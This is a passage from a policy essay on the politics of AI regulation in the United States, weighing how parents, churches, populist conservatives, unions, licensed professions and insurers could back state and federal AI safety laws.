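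Several states passed chatbot laws while these cases were under way. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. From July 2027, operators will report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

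New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicide and reminders but applies them to users of all ages. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties. In 2026 Washington State added a ban on manipulative techniques that keep minors talking, and Idaho regulates chatbots for children too.

Parents also suffered a defeat when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

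These laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company can refer every suicidal user to a crisis line without checking whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The lawsuits are more relevant because they ask courts to make developers pay for foreseeable harm. If parents won on that principle, a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack could cite the ruling. The lawsuits could also force a company to hand over records of how it tested a model before release. But a company can avoid a ruling by settling, as Character.AI did with Garcia.

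Parents' political support is also easy to separate from AI safety. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican and former school counsellor, wrote an open letter against the 2025 moratorium because it would have undone a new Texas law protecting children. She also told Woolf that Texas should remain a "light touch regulation state". A federal bill that exempted child-safety laws would remove her stated reason to object, even if it blocked every state law on frontier models. Trump's December 2025 order proposed such an exemption.

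### What churches have asked for

Religious bodies began issuing statements on AI before most legislatures did. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that describes AI as a tool, says people remain responsible for decisions made with it, and condemns weapons that select targets without human control. Pope Leo XIV warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical in May 2026. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition for limits on AI, directs readers to coverage of the encyclical.

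Moral guidance of this kind is hard to turn into a bill. Some religious leaders have been more specific, but they do not all want the same thing. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. A year later, around three dozen church leaders signed a conservative letter asking Trump to require government testing of frontier models, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

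The religious argument against superintelligence does not depend on evidence of danger. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth, which nothing else should take. Joe Allen, a writer on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. People who hold this view would not settle for better parental controls, so they are harder to placate than supporters of chatbot laws. Audits might not satisfy them either, since an audit can show that a company followed its safety plan but not that it should be building the model at all.

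Other believers have more everyday concerns. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the 2025 letter, trains other pastors and mainly worries that AI will write their sermons, which no AI safety rule addresses.

Churches are better organised than almost any other group in this debate. They have staff, buildings and members in every congressional district, and people attend for reasons unrelated to AI. By Olson's by-product argument, churches could take up the issue with little extra effort. So far, though, most of the visible activity has been leaders signing letters, which does not commit their congregations to phone a senator.

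### The populist right

Trump's coalition includes technology investors who want few rules on AI and populists who distrust the technology companies. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House and the most prominent of the populists, has warned for more than a year that AI could destroy jobs on a large scale. During the moratorium fight of 2025, Bannon and others contacted Senator Marsha Blackburn's office to protest her compromise with Ted Cruz, shortly before she abandoned it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, objected instead that the moratorium violated states' rights, and said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

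Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced bills on both children's safety and frontier models. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, or face fines of $1 million a day. The next month they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies check users' ages. The testing bill goes well beyond California's SB 53, but age checks could become law everywhere without changing how developers test frontier models.

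Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him in May 2026 for an executive order on frontier models. Their letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems, which is more than any state law requires.

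Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories also included Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on AI risk for years. Humans First also employs a head of "left coalition". The letter is therefore weaker evidence of independent conservative demand than the number of signatures suggests.

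Republican voters seem sympathetic. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79 percent favoured government testing of AI models before release. Fortune reported this result in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), the same week that Trump abandoned a planned AI executive order. On 2 June he signed an order that, according to AI Directory, asked developers to volunteer for safety reviews. By the end of July the administration had still not released a clear process for evaluating advanced AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

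The populists helped produce the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, but a year later they could not get mandatory testing from a president they supported. In 2025 they needed only a few Republican senators to break with the White House. Granting the 2026 letter's request would have required the White House to change its own policy, and Axios reported that most officials there wanted light regulation.

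### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. The meeting was so secret that guests did not know who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders and conservative academics as well as union officials and progressive organisers.

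The institute published the result on 4 March. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes. The seven under "Keeping Humans in Charge" all apply to frontier models, as do several on companies' accountability. Most of the others concern children, privacy, monopolies or the place of AI in society. The table shows how a selection of them relates to AI safety rules:

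| Principle | What it asks for | Bearing on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Direct; far stricter than any state law |
| Independent Oversight | Outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Direct |
| Off-Switch | A way for operators to shut powerful systems down promptly | Direct |
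| Developer Liability | Legal liability for defects and inadequate safety controls | Direct, though it covers ordinary products too |
| Personal Liability | Criminal penalties for executives over catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children | Direct for catastrophic harm |
| Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | Tests of whether chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts and mental illness | Slight |
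| Child Protection | No exploiting children through emotional attachment | None |
| Bot-or-Not Labeling | Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | None |
| No AI Personhood | No legal personhood for AI systems | Slight |

The principle on testing would not require a developer to check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, which the conservative letter asked for two months later.

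Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The text does not define superintelligence, set a threshold for a "powerful" system, or name anyone to decide when scientists agree. It also does not mention China or pre-emption, the main dispute in Congress. Some signatories had doubts even about principles this general. Project Liberty Institute, which promotes user control of data, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

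The list of supporters is still unusual. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the organisers' press release, names Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Megan Garcia, several parents' groups and some large unions signed. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual. Neither his association nor the US Catholic bishops' conference appears among the organisations listed on the declaration's website. That list includes a travel guide, a river club and several duplicates, so its length is weak evidence of political strength.

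A survey of 1,004 likely voters accompanied the declaration. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent preferred an approach that kept humans in charge, while 10 percent preferred fast development with few rules. Among Trump voters, 73 percent chose the first approach. But that option also included protections for children, privacy and relationships, so the result cannot show how many people care about frontier models. On the more useful question about superintelligence, 69 percent favoured a ban until scientists agree that it can be developed safely, and 9 percent opposed one. Neither question measured whether the issue would change anyone's vote.

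### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reported that several hundred people attended. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon, who spoke after him, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

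The two men disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Pursuing both plans at once would be difficult, because a treaty needs China's cooperation and a complete technology embargo would make that harder to get.

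They also disagreed about method. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, while Bannon thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action. An executive order is quicker, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. If cross-partisan pressure produced only an order, AI safety rules might not last long.

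Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The Assembly may have had little to do with her endorsement, which also followed a week of warnings and disclosures about AI safety incidents. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found enthusiasm among attendees but no clear path to action, and noted that the members of Congress who spoke were divided over how to regulate AI.

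The joint efforts have had smaller results. In March Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute also began an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre helped set up the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and a staff to coordinate policy. None of this has produced a binding rule on frontier models.

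### The dispute over broad alliances

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues against popular organising of this kind. Leicht observes that the technical case for AI safety does not draw crowds, so a movement would have to attract people through concerns about jobs or the environment, or through dislike of technology companies. Those causes could then come to dominate it, and politicians could satisfy it with popular measures that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

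He adds that useful AI policies change quickly, while movements need fixed demands. A campaign built around pausing AI development at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be useless. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths on the roads. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, so leaders who changed their demands would struggle to prove to members that they had not betrayed the cause.

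Leicht also worries about losing the public support that already exists. He thinks senators took opposition to the moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety donors had organised it, the industry could have dismissed it as manufactured. Extreme protesters could similarly discredit respectable experts. He prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on specific bills.

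Some people inside AI safety share the fear of being outnumbered. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on testing AI, told Transformer, a news site about AI, that allies who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the people who know it best. He gave arguments over data centers' water use as an example. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also reports that Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, worries that AI could become as partisan as climate change. His group does want a broad movement, and it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions.

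Organisers reply that AI safety is too unpopular to succeed alone. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. A San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people in March 2026. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that people will turn out over jobs, surveillance and their children. He sees these concerns as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few unaccountable companies have too much power. He says Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, calls present harms "side roads" to the same destination.

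The declaration gives some support to the organisers' view. Parents' groups, unions and evangelicals accepted its ban on superintelligence, even though the wording is almost identical to an earlier Future of Life Institute statement. The broader coalition therefore kept the most extreme concern, which Leicht had feared it would drop. The declaration sets no technical thresholds, which avoids the problem he raised of demands becoming outdated but also leaves legislators with little to enact.

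Leicht has the better case on results. Parents' concerns produced chatbot laws, while the state AI safety laws owe more to specialised advocates, such as Encode in California. But Encode also signed the declaration, so an organisation can work on a technical bill and still belong to a broad alliance.

Some evidence also supports his warning about extremists. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He later said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's writer suggests that political organising gives angry people a safer outlet, citing the climate movement's long and mostly peaceful record. However,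 one attack is not enough evidence to show whether organising makes violence more or less likely.

Leicht's 2026 essay *The Flood* adds the more practical objection that most of the unions, child-safety advocates and populists that safety groups had allied with to defeat the moratorium would never trade state laws for narrow federal rules on frontier AI. He thinks this helps explain why leading safety groups attacked the Great American AI Act, which offered such a trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign against Lori Trahan did not mention the draft act's safety provisions, and one of its advertisements ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

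Several safety groups later praised the sponsors' second bill, the narrower FRONTIER Act, which weakens this objection. Refusing the first offer may have helped win a better one, and the alliance did not stop these groups from changing their position. Leicht's concern would be harder to answer if Congress were about to vote, because safety groups might then have to choose between a good frontier law and allies who still opposed it.

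So far, the broad alliance has been most effective at blocking bad bills. Drafting a safety law requires people who will follow the technical details for years, and neither the declaration nor the Assembly created a group of parents or churches that does this.

### How the three groups compare

| Test | Parents | Churches | Populist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Very large for bereaved families, smaller for others | Moral and religious | Jobs and distrust of technology companies |
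| Organisation | Small groups with skilled lawyers | Strong, but rarely used on AI | Large audiences, few lasting membership bodies |
| Reach | Every district and both parties | Every district | Mainly Republican districts |
| Fit | Good on liability, weak on most other rules | Good on superintelligence for some, vague on testing | Good on testing and approval, weak on treaties |
| Staying power | Good, as new parents face the same products | Good institutions, uncertain interest in AI | Depends on a few leaders and on Trump |

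The populist right asks for the strictest frontier AI rules of the three groups but is the least dependable. Bannon reaches a large audience through a podcast, but he holds no office that would pass to a successor, as an attorney general does. His influence could also fall if Trump's successor as Republican leader sided with the technology investors. Churches will certainly still exist in ten years, but they may have moved on to other subjects.

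Parents could help most on liability. The declaration's principle on criminal penalties covers executives responsible for catastrophic harm as well as those responsible for banned products aimed at children. A legislature could likewise pass one civil liability statute that made developers liable for inadequate safety controls, whether the victim was a child using a chatbot or a hospital hit by a cyberattack. Parents would then have a reason to defend a law that also covered frontier risks. Developers would probably offer to keep the section on children if the rest were removed, so the statute would protect against frontier risks only if parents' groups rejected that offer.

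## Unions and licensed professions

Therapists and nurses object to some of the same software that worries parents, and they also have incomes to protect. A state licence reserves certain work for the people who hold it, so a chatbot that does that work without a licence makes theirs less valuable.

### Why a licence resembles a franchise

Licensing laws can stop a company from selling therapy without a therapist, much as many franchise laws stop a carmaker from selling cars without a dealer. More than a quarter of American workers need a licence for their jobs, according to the Obama White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015), and nurses and social workers live in every legislative district. Their state associations offer the kind of selective benefits Olson described, such as training and help with insurance. Because states issue the licences, these associations also tend to know the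 legislators and officials who would decide on an AI bill. Taxi owners lacked those contacts when Uber lobbied state governments.

An AI company has less leverage over therapists than a carmaker has over its dealers, because dealers need the carmaker's products while therapists can work without AI. Most nurses, however, are employees, so a hospital can buy the software and tell them to use it. That makes both the hospital and the developer their opponents.

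### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Bob Morgan, an Illinois state representative, introduced a bill on AI therapy in January 2025, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers publicly supported it. Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025) records that the House passed the bill in April and the Senate in May. The legislature was unanimous, according to OPEN MINDS, a firm that follows the mental health industry. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 1 August, a month after the US Senate voted against the moratorium on state AI laws.

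Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act also limits what those professionals can do with AI:

| Task | May a therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and insurance claims | Yes |
| Notes from a recorded or transcribed session | Yes, if the client has agreed after written notice |
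| Treatment plans and recommendations | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Therapeutic conversation with a client | No |
| Detecting a client's emotions | No |

A therapist in Peoria could therefore use software to write up a session but could not let a chatbot answer the client. Agreeing to a company's general terms of use does not count as consent.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also licenses therapists, can investigate suspected violations. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The act gives clients no right to sue.

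The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials not presented as therapy. A company might try to use the last exemption by calling its chatbot a wellness coach. The department could reject that argument, because the act's definition of therapy includes services that "improve" a person's mental health. General chatbots are a harder case, because people confide in them even when companies don't sell them as therapy.

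Utah had chosen in March 2025 to regulate mental health chatbots rather than ban them, partly by making them disclose that they are AI, and Nevada had passed its own ban on AI therapy in June. That October, California barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Several states were working on the problem at once, so the similarity of their laws is weak evidence that any of them copied Illinois.

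These laws, like the chatbot laws for children, do not restrict frontier models themselves. A company can comply with the Illinois act by withdrawing a therapy product and still sell the underlying model.

### Nurses and physicians in California

The California Nurses Association has more than 100,000 members and sponsored two AI bills in 2026. One of them, AB 1979, bars health care companies from using AI to replace a licensed professional's clinical judgment. It also applies medical confidentiality law to health chatbots that read people's records (National Nurses United, *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*).

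AB 2575 went further. It would have required hospitals to give staff certain information about their AI tools and protected workers who overrode those tools from retaliation, according to a California Assembly analysis. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, it would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override an AI tool was a "superseding cause". This is a later event that ends a defendant's own responsibility for the harm. For example, if a hospital's software recommended a dangerous dose, a tired nurse gave it and the patient sued, the developer could not have used this defence by pointing to the nurse's failure to override the software. California law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

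Hospital companies, health plans and technology groups lobbied against both bills, and some health professionals wrote to oppose AB 2575. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575. The union National Nurses United said in *Governor Newsom fails Californians by refusing to sign law protecting nurses* (2026) that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI.

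Newsom approved the bill that kept a licensed person in charge and rejected the one that was closer to an AI safety law. The rejected bill's provisions for clear liability and protection from retaliation would be useful against frontier developers too, but they would have burdened hospitals and developers the most.

Other professions have won rules that keep a human in charge. In 2024 Newsom signed a bill, sponsored by the California Medical Association, under which only a licensed clinician can decide to deny a health insurance claim for care as medically unnecessary. A 2026 law stops lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

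### The AFL-CIO's programme

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published a "workers first" programme on AI in October 2025. The programme calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, better training and more transparency from companies. The federation has concentrated on the states, where it has a task force on AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, joined union leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina at a press conference in Sacramento to ask for state laws (AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*).

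The best-known bill from this campaign is California's "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Newsom vetoed the first version in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. In February 2026, union leaders from several states warned him that his decisions on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts seven wins among the nine bills that unions pressed him to sign that year.

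The announcement by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) covers most of the laws below, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) gives more detail on the workplace ones:

| Bill | What it does | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (2025) | Regulates AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (2026) | Bars employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers | Signed |
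| SB 951 (2026) | Makes employers disclose AI's role in certain mass layoffs | Signed |
| AB 1883 (2026) | Restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions | Signed |
| AB 2148 (2026) | Requires public school employees to be people | Signed |
| AB 1609 (2026) | Gives customers a human representative within 15 minutes of a request | Signed |
| AB 2575 (2026) | Protects health workers who override AI | Vetoed |

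The unions' threat probably helped, but SB 947 also appears narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

Illinois legislators passed the therapy bill unanimously, but the unions' bills divided legislators in California. SB 947 passed 28 to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly, according to Sen. McNerney's office. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 28 to 9 for AB 1883, along party lines. Similar bills would be hard to pass in a Republican legislature.

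By late October the AFL-CIO was also writing its own AI bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*.

### Truck drivers and performers

The Teamsters, a union outside the AFL-CIO, want a person in every autonomous truck and robotaxi. Their president, Sean O'Brien, calls this person a "safety operator". California's legislature passed bills that would have required one in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

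In April 2026 California began to allow companies to test autonomous heavy trucks on public roads (The Last Driver License Holder, *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*, 2026). Teamsters California sued the Department of Motor Vehicles in August over the new rules, which let companies seek permits for heavy trucks with no driver (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Kodiak received the first testing permit later that month. California's next governor will also face the dispute (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026).

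Estimates of the jobs at stake differ widely. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's figure as about 400,000, while *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) gives 200,000. Autonomous-driving companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths and injuries to justify keeping them once the technology is safer. This objection is serious against a permanent rule but weaker against a temporary one that ends when a company has proved its trucks safe.

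Performers' unions have won protection mainly through contracts. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica. Video game performers won similar consent rules in 2025 after a strike of almost a year. Unlike a state AI law, a contract would remain in force if Congress pre-empted all such laws. But it binds only the companies that sign it, and the union has to bargain over AI again when it expires after a few years.

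### Why unions disagree about data centers

Data centers have become one of the main sources of work for building trades unions, which represent electricians, plumbers and other construction workers. In June 2026, private spending on non-residential construction other than data centers was almost 8 percent lower than a year earlier. Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction that month, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

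Construction unions now campaign alongside AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. In September the electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and two other unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance opposes bans on data center construction and gives AI companies some of the political reach they lack. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the alliance will begin in seven states, including Texas and Ohio, and plans to get union members to lobby officials.

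Office workers' unions have more to lose than electricians' unions from the technology that data centers make possible. After Don Slaiman of the Northern Virginia electricians defended data centers in the *New York Times*, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centers because of that technology.

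Teachers' unions support some uses of AI and oppose others. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national moratorium on data centers. But its California affiliate sponsored the law that requires public school employees to be people.

Shuler has to keep all these unions in one federation. Mills Rodrigo reports that the leadership is reluctant to side with opponents of data centers because the unions are divided. Stanciuc quotes Shuler as saying in October that "Data centers will be built." That position is consistent with the AFL-CIO's programme, which deals with how employers use AI and does not try to stop companies from building it.

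The building trades could also seek concessions from AI companies. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI lets construction unions make demands on safety and job protection. A union that refused to build for a developer without outside audits would have real bargaining power, but it would be asking members to give up well-paid work for a benefit shared with everyone, which is the free-rider problem again.

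### Demands that reach frontier models

Unions and licensed professions mostly want humans to hold particular jobs or take part in particular decisions. Employers can meet these demands without any change to how developers test frontier models, for example by having a manager check every dismissal or putting a driver in every truck. Autonomous trucks mostly rely on specialised driving systems, which SB 53 does not cover.

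Unions have also shown that they will not accept audits of frontier models on just any terms. Union leaders rejected the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that combined frontier audits with pre-emption, even though Tech Times notes that it would have left states' labour protections in place. They may have expected to need new state laws on AI development, or distrusted the bargain.

Three of their demands do overlap with AI safety rules, and legislators could write them broadly enough to cover both:

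- *Whistleblower protection.* A law that protected any worker who reported a dangerous AI system in good faith would cover a nurse and an engineer at a frontier developer. California's SB 53 protects only some employees of frontier developers.
- *Incident reporting.* Nurses often see an AI tool fail before its developer does. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a wrong dose would rarely qualify, so hospital staff have little reason to defend that system. A wider category of reports would give them one.
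- *Developer liability.* A legislature could extend AB 2575's rule beyond health care. If an AI agent gave a power company's control room a disastrous instruction, the developer could not then escape liability by blaming the engineer who failed to stop it.

The veto of AB 2575 suggests that hospitals and technology companies would resist all three. A broader bill would add opponents, but it would also bring nurses together with AI safety groups that rarely have members who work in hospitals.

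### Incomes and patient safety

Critics of these rules say professions use safety as an excuse to protect their incomes, and there is evidence for this. In North Carolina, a licensing board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no automatic immunity from antitrust law. The White House report from the same year found that unlicensed workers earned 10 to 15 percent less than licensed workers with similar education and experience, and that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent. Stricter licensing improved quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed.

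A ban on AI therapy may also deny help to people who cannot afford a therapist. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to a therapy chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among the chatbot's users, considerably more than among people on the waiting list. But researchers monitored the conversations, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist.

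The professions reply that patients cannot easily judge the quality of their care, and that someone must be accountable for mistakes. "Every day, nurses catch the errors that would otherwise reach the bedside," said Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association. Licensing has sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Anderson and colleagues, found that fewer mothers died after American states began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century.

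These studies mostly concern who may do a job, so they provide little evidence on whether a licensed person should supervise software. The case for such supervision will also weaken wherever AI becomes more reliable than the person checking it. The objection applies less to the three demands that overlap with AI safety, because they do not reserve work for union members or licence holders. For example, protecting nurses from punishment for reporting a faulty tool does not keep competitors out of the market.

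### How far AI safety rules could rely on them

The licensed professions are the closest match in this debate to the car dealers. Their members have a large and obvious stake in their own work, and their associations reach every district and both parties. They should also last as a constituency, because a state that issues licences has to keep deciding what the licence covers. But a social workers' association has no particular reason to defend a law on safety plans for frontier models, and its members' interests may change as they come to depend on AI themselves.

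Unions have more staff, more legislative experience and money for campaigns, but more than half of the country's 14.3 million union members lived in seven states in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. California and New York had the most members, and the seven also included Illinois. That makes unions more useful for defending the three existing state AI safety laws than for winning votes in Congress. Unions could also weaken just when AI harms their members most, because they lose dues when employers automate their members' jobs.

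Neither group is likely to make frontier safety a priority, and the building trades may actively oppose rules that slow construction. Nurses are the best prospect, since their union has spent months lobbying for protection from retaliation and for developer liability. AI safety groups could offer to help them bring back AB 2575 under California's next governor, and ask in return that its protections cover workers at frontier developers.

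## Insurers and other businesses that pay for AI failures

Nurses worry that they will take the blame for mistakes made by a developer's software. Insurers, and businesses that use AI they did not build, may have to pay for those mistakes.

A company that pays for accidents gains when they become rarer, even if another company pays to prevent them. Suppose an insurer covers five million cars and pays an average of $400 per car in injury claims each year. A safety rule that cut these claims by a tenth would save it $200 million a year, while carmakers paid for the new equipment. Competition would eventually make the insurer pass much of the saving on to drivers, but it would keep its customers because nearly every state requires drivers to have insurance.

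Most businesses can choose whether to insure against AI failures. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers may fear being "too successful" at reducing the risks of voluntary customers, who can then stop buying cover. Car insurers had less reason to worry about this.

### Car insurers and the airbag

Car insurers dealt with the free-rider problem by sharing the cost of safety work. In 1959 three associations representing 80 percent of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. It first supported other people's road safety work and became an independent research organisation about ten years later. The institute is now best known for its crash tests, and a sister body publishes insurance losses by make and model.

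Federal officials first proposed an airbag rule in 1969. The dispute that followed was over "passive restraints", meaning airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. LSU Law's timeline shows that the rule changed with each president. In 1974 Congress reserved the right to veto any new version. President Ford's transportation department withdrew the rule, President Carter's brought it back for 1982, and President Reagan's withdrew it again in 1981. Reagan's officials reasoned that carmakers would comply by fitting automatic belts that drivers could disconnect.

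State Farm, then the largest car insurer, and an association of smaller insurers challenged the withdrawal in court. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

The ruling only sent the question back to the department, which in 1984 required airbags or automatic belts in all cars after 1989. That rule would lapse if seat belt laws came to cover two thirds of the population, so carmakers had a reason to campaign for such laws. Congress later required airbags in cars and light trucks by September 1998, 29 years after the first proposal.

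Insurers also promoted airbags outside the courts. The heads of their institute and of an insurers' association testified at the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags*, alongside a public health association and a consumer group. In the 1980s Travelers bought 1,450 Ford Tempos with airbags and Aetna about 600, so carmakers had at least some guaranteed buyers.

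Insurers' financial gains from airbags are hard to estimate because belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving also reduced road deaths, airbags are expensive to replace after a crash, and drivers received part of the saving. State Farm evidently still thought this kind of work was worthwhile. The company says its later research with a children's hospital supported two federal and 32 state laws on child passengers.

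Under the 1983 case, a group with money and lawyers could make a federal agency justify weakening an AI safety rule. The precedent would not stop Congress or a state legislature from repealing the underlying law, and state agencies answer to their own states' courts.

### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by preparing not to pay for its failures. Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover its failures by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies, and that insurers have not priced it.

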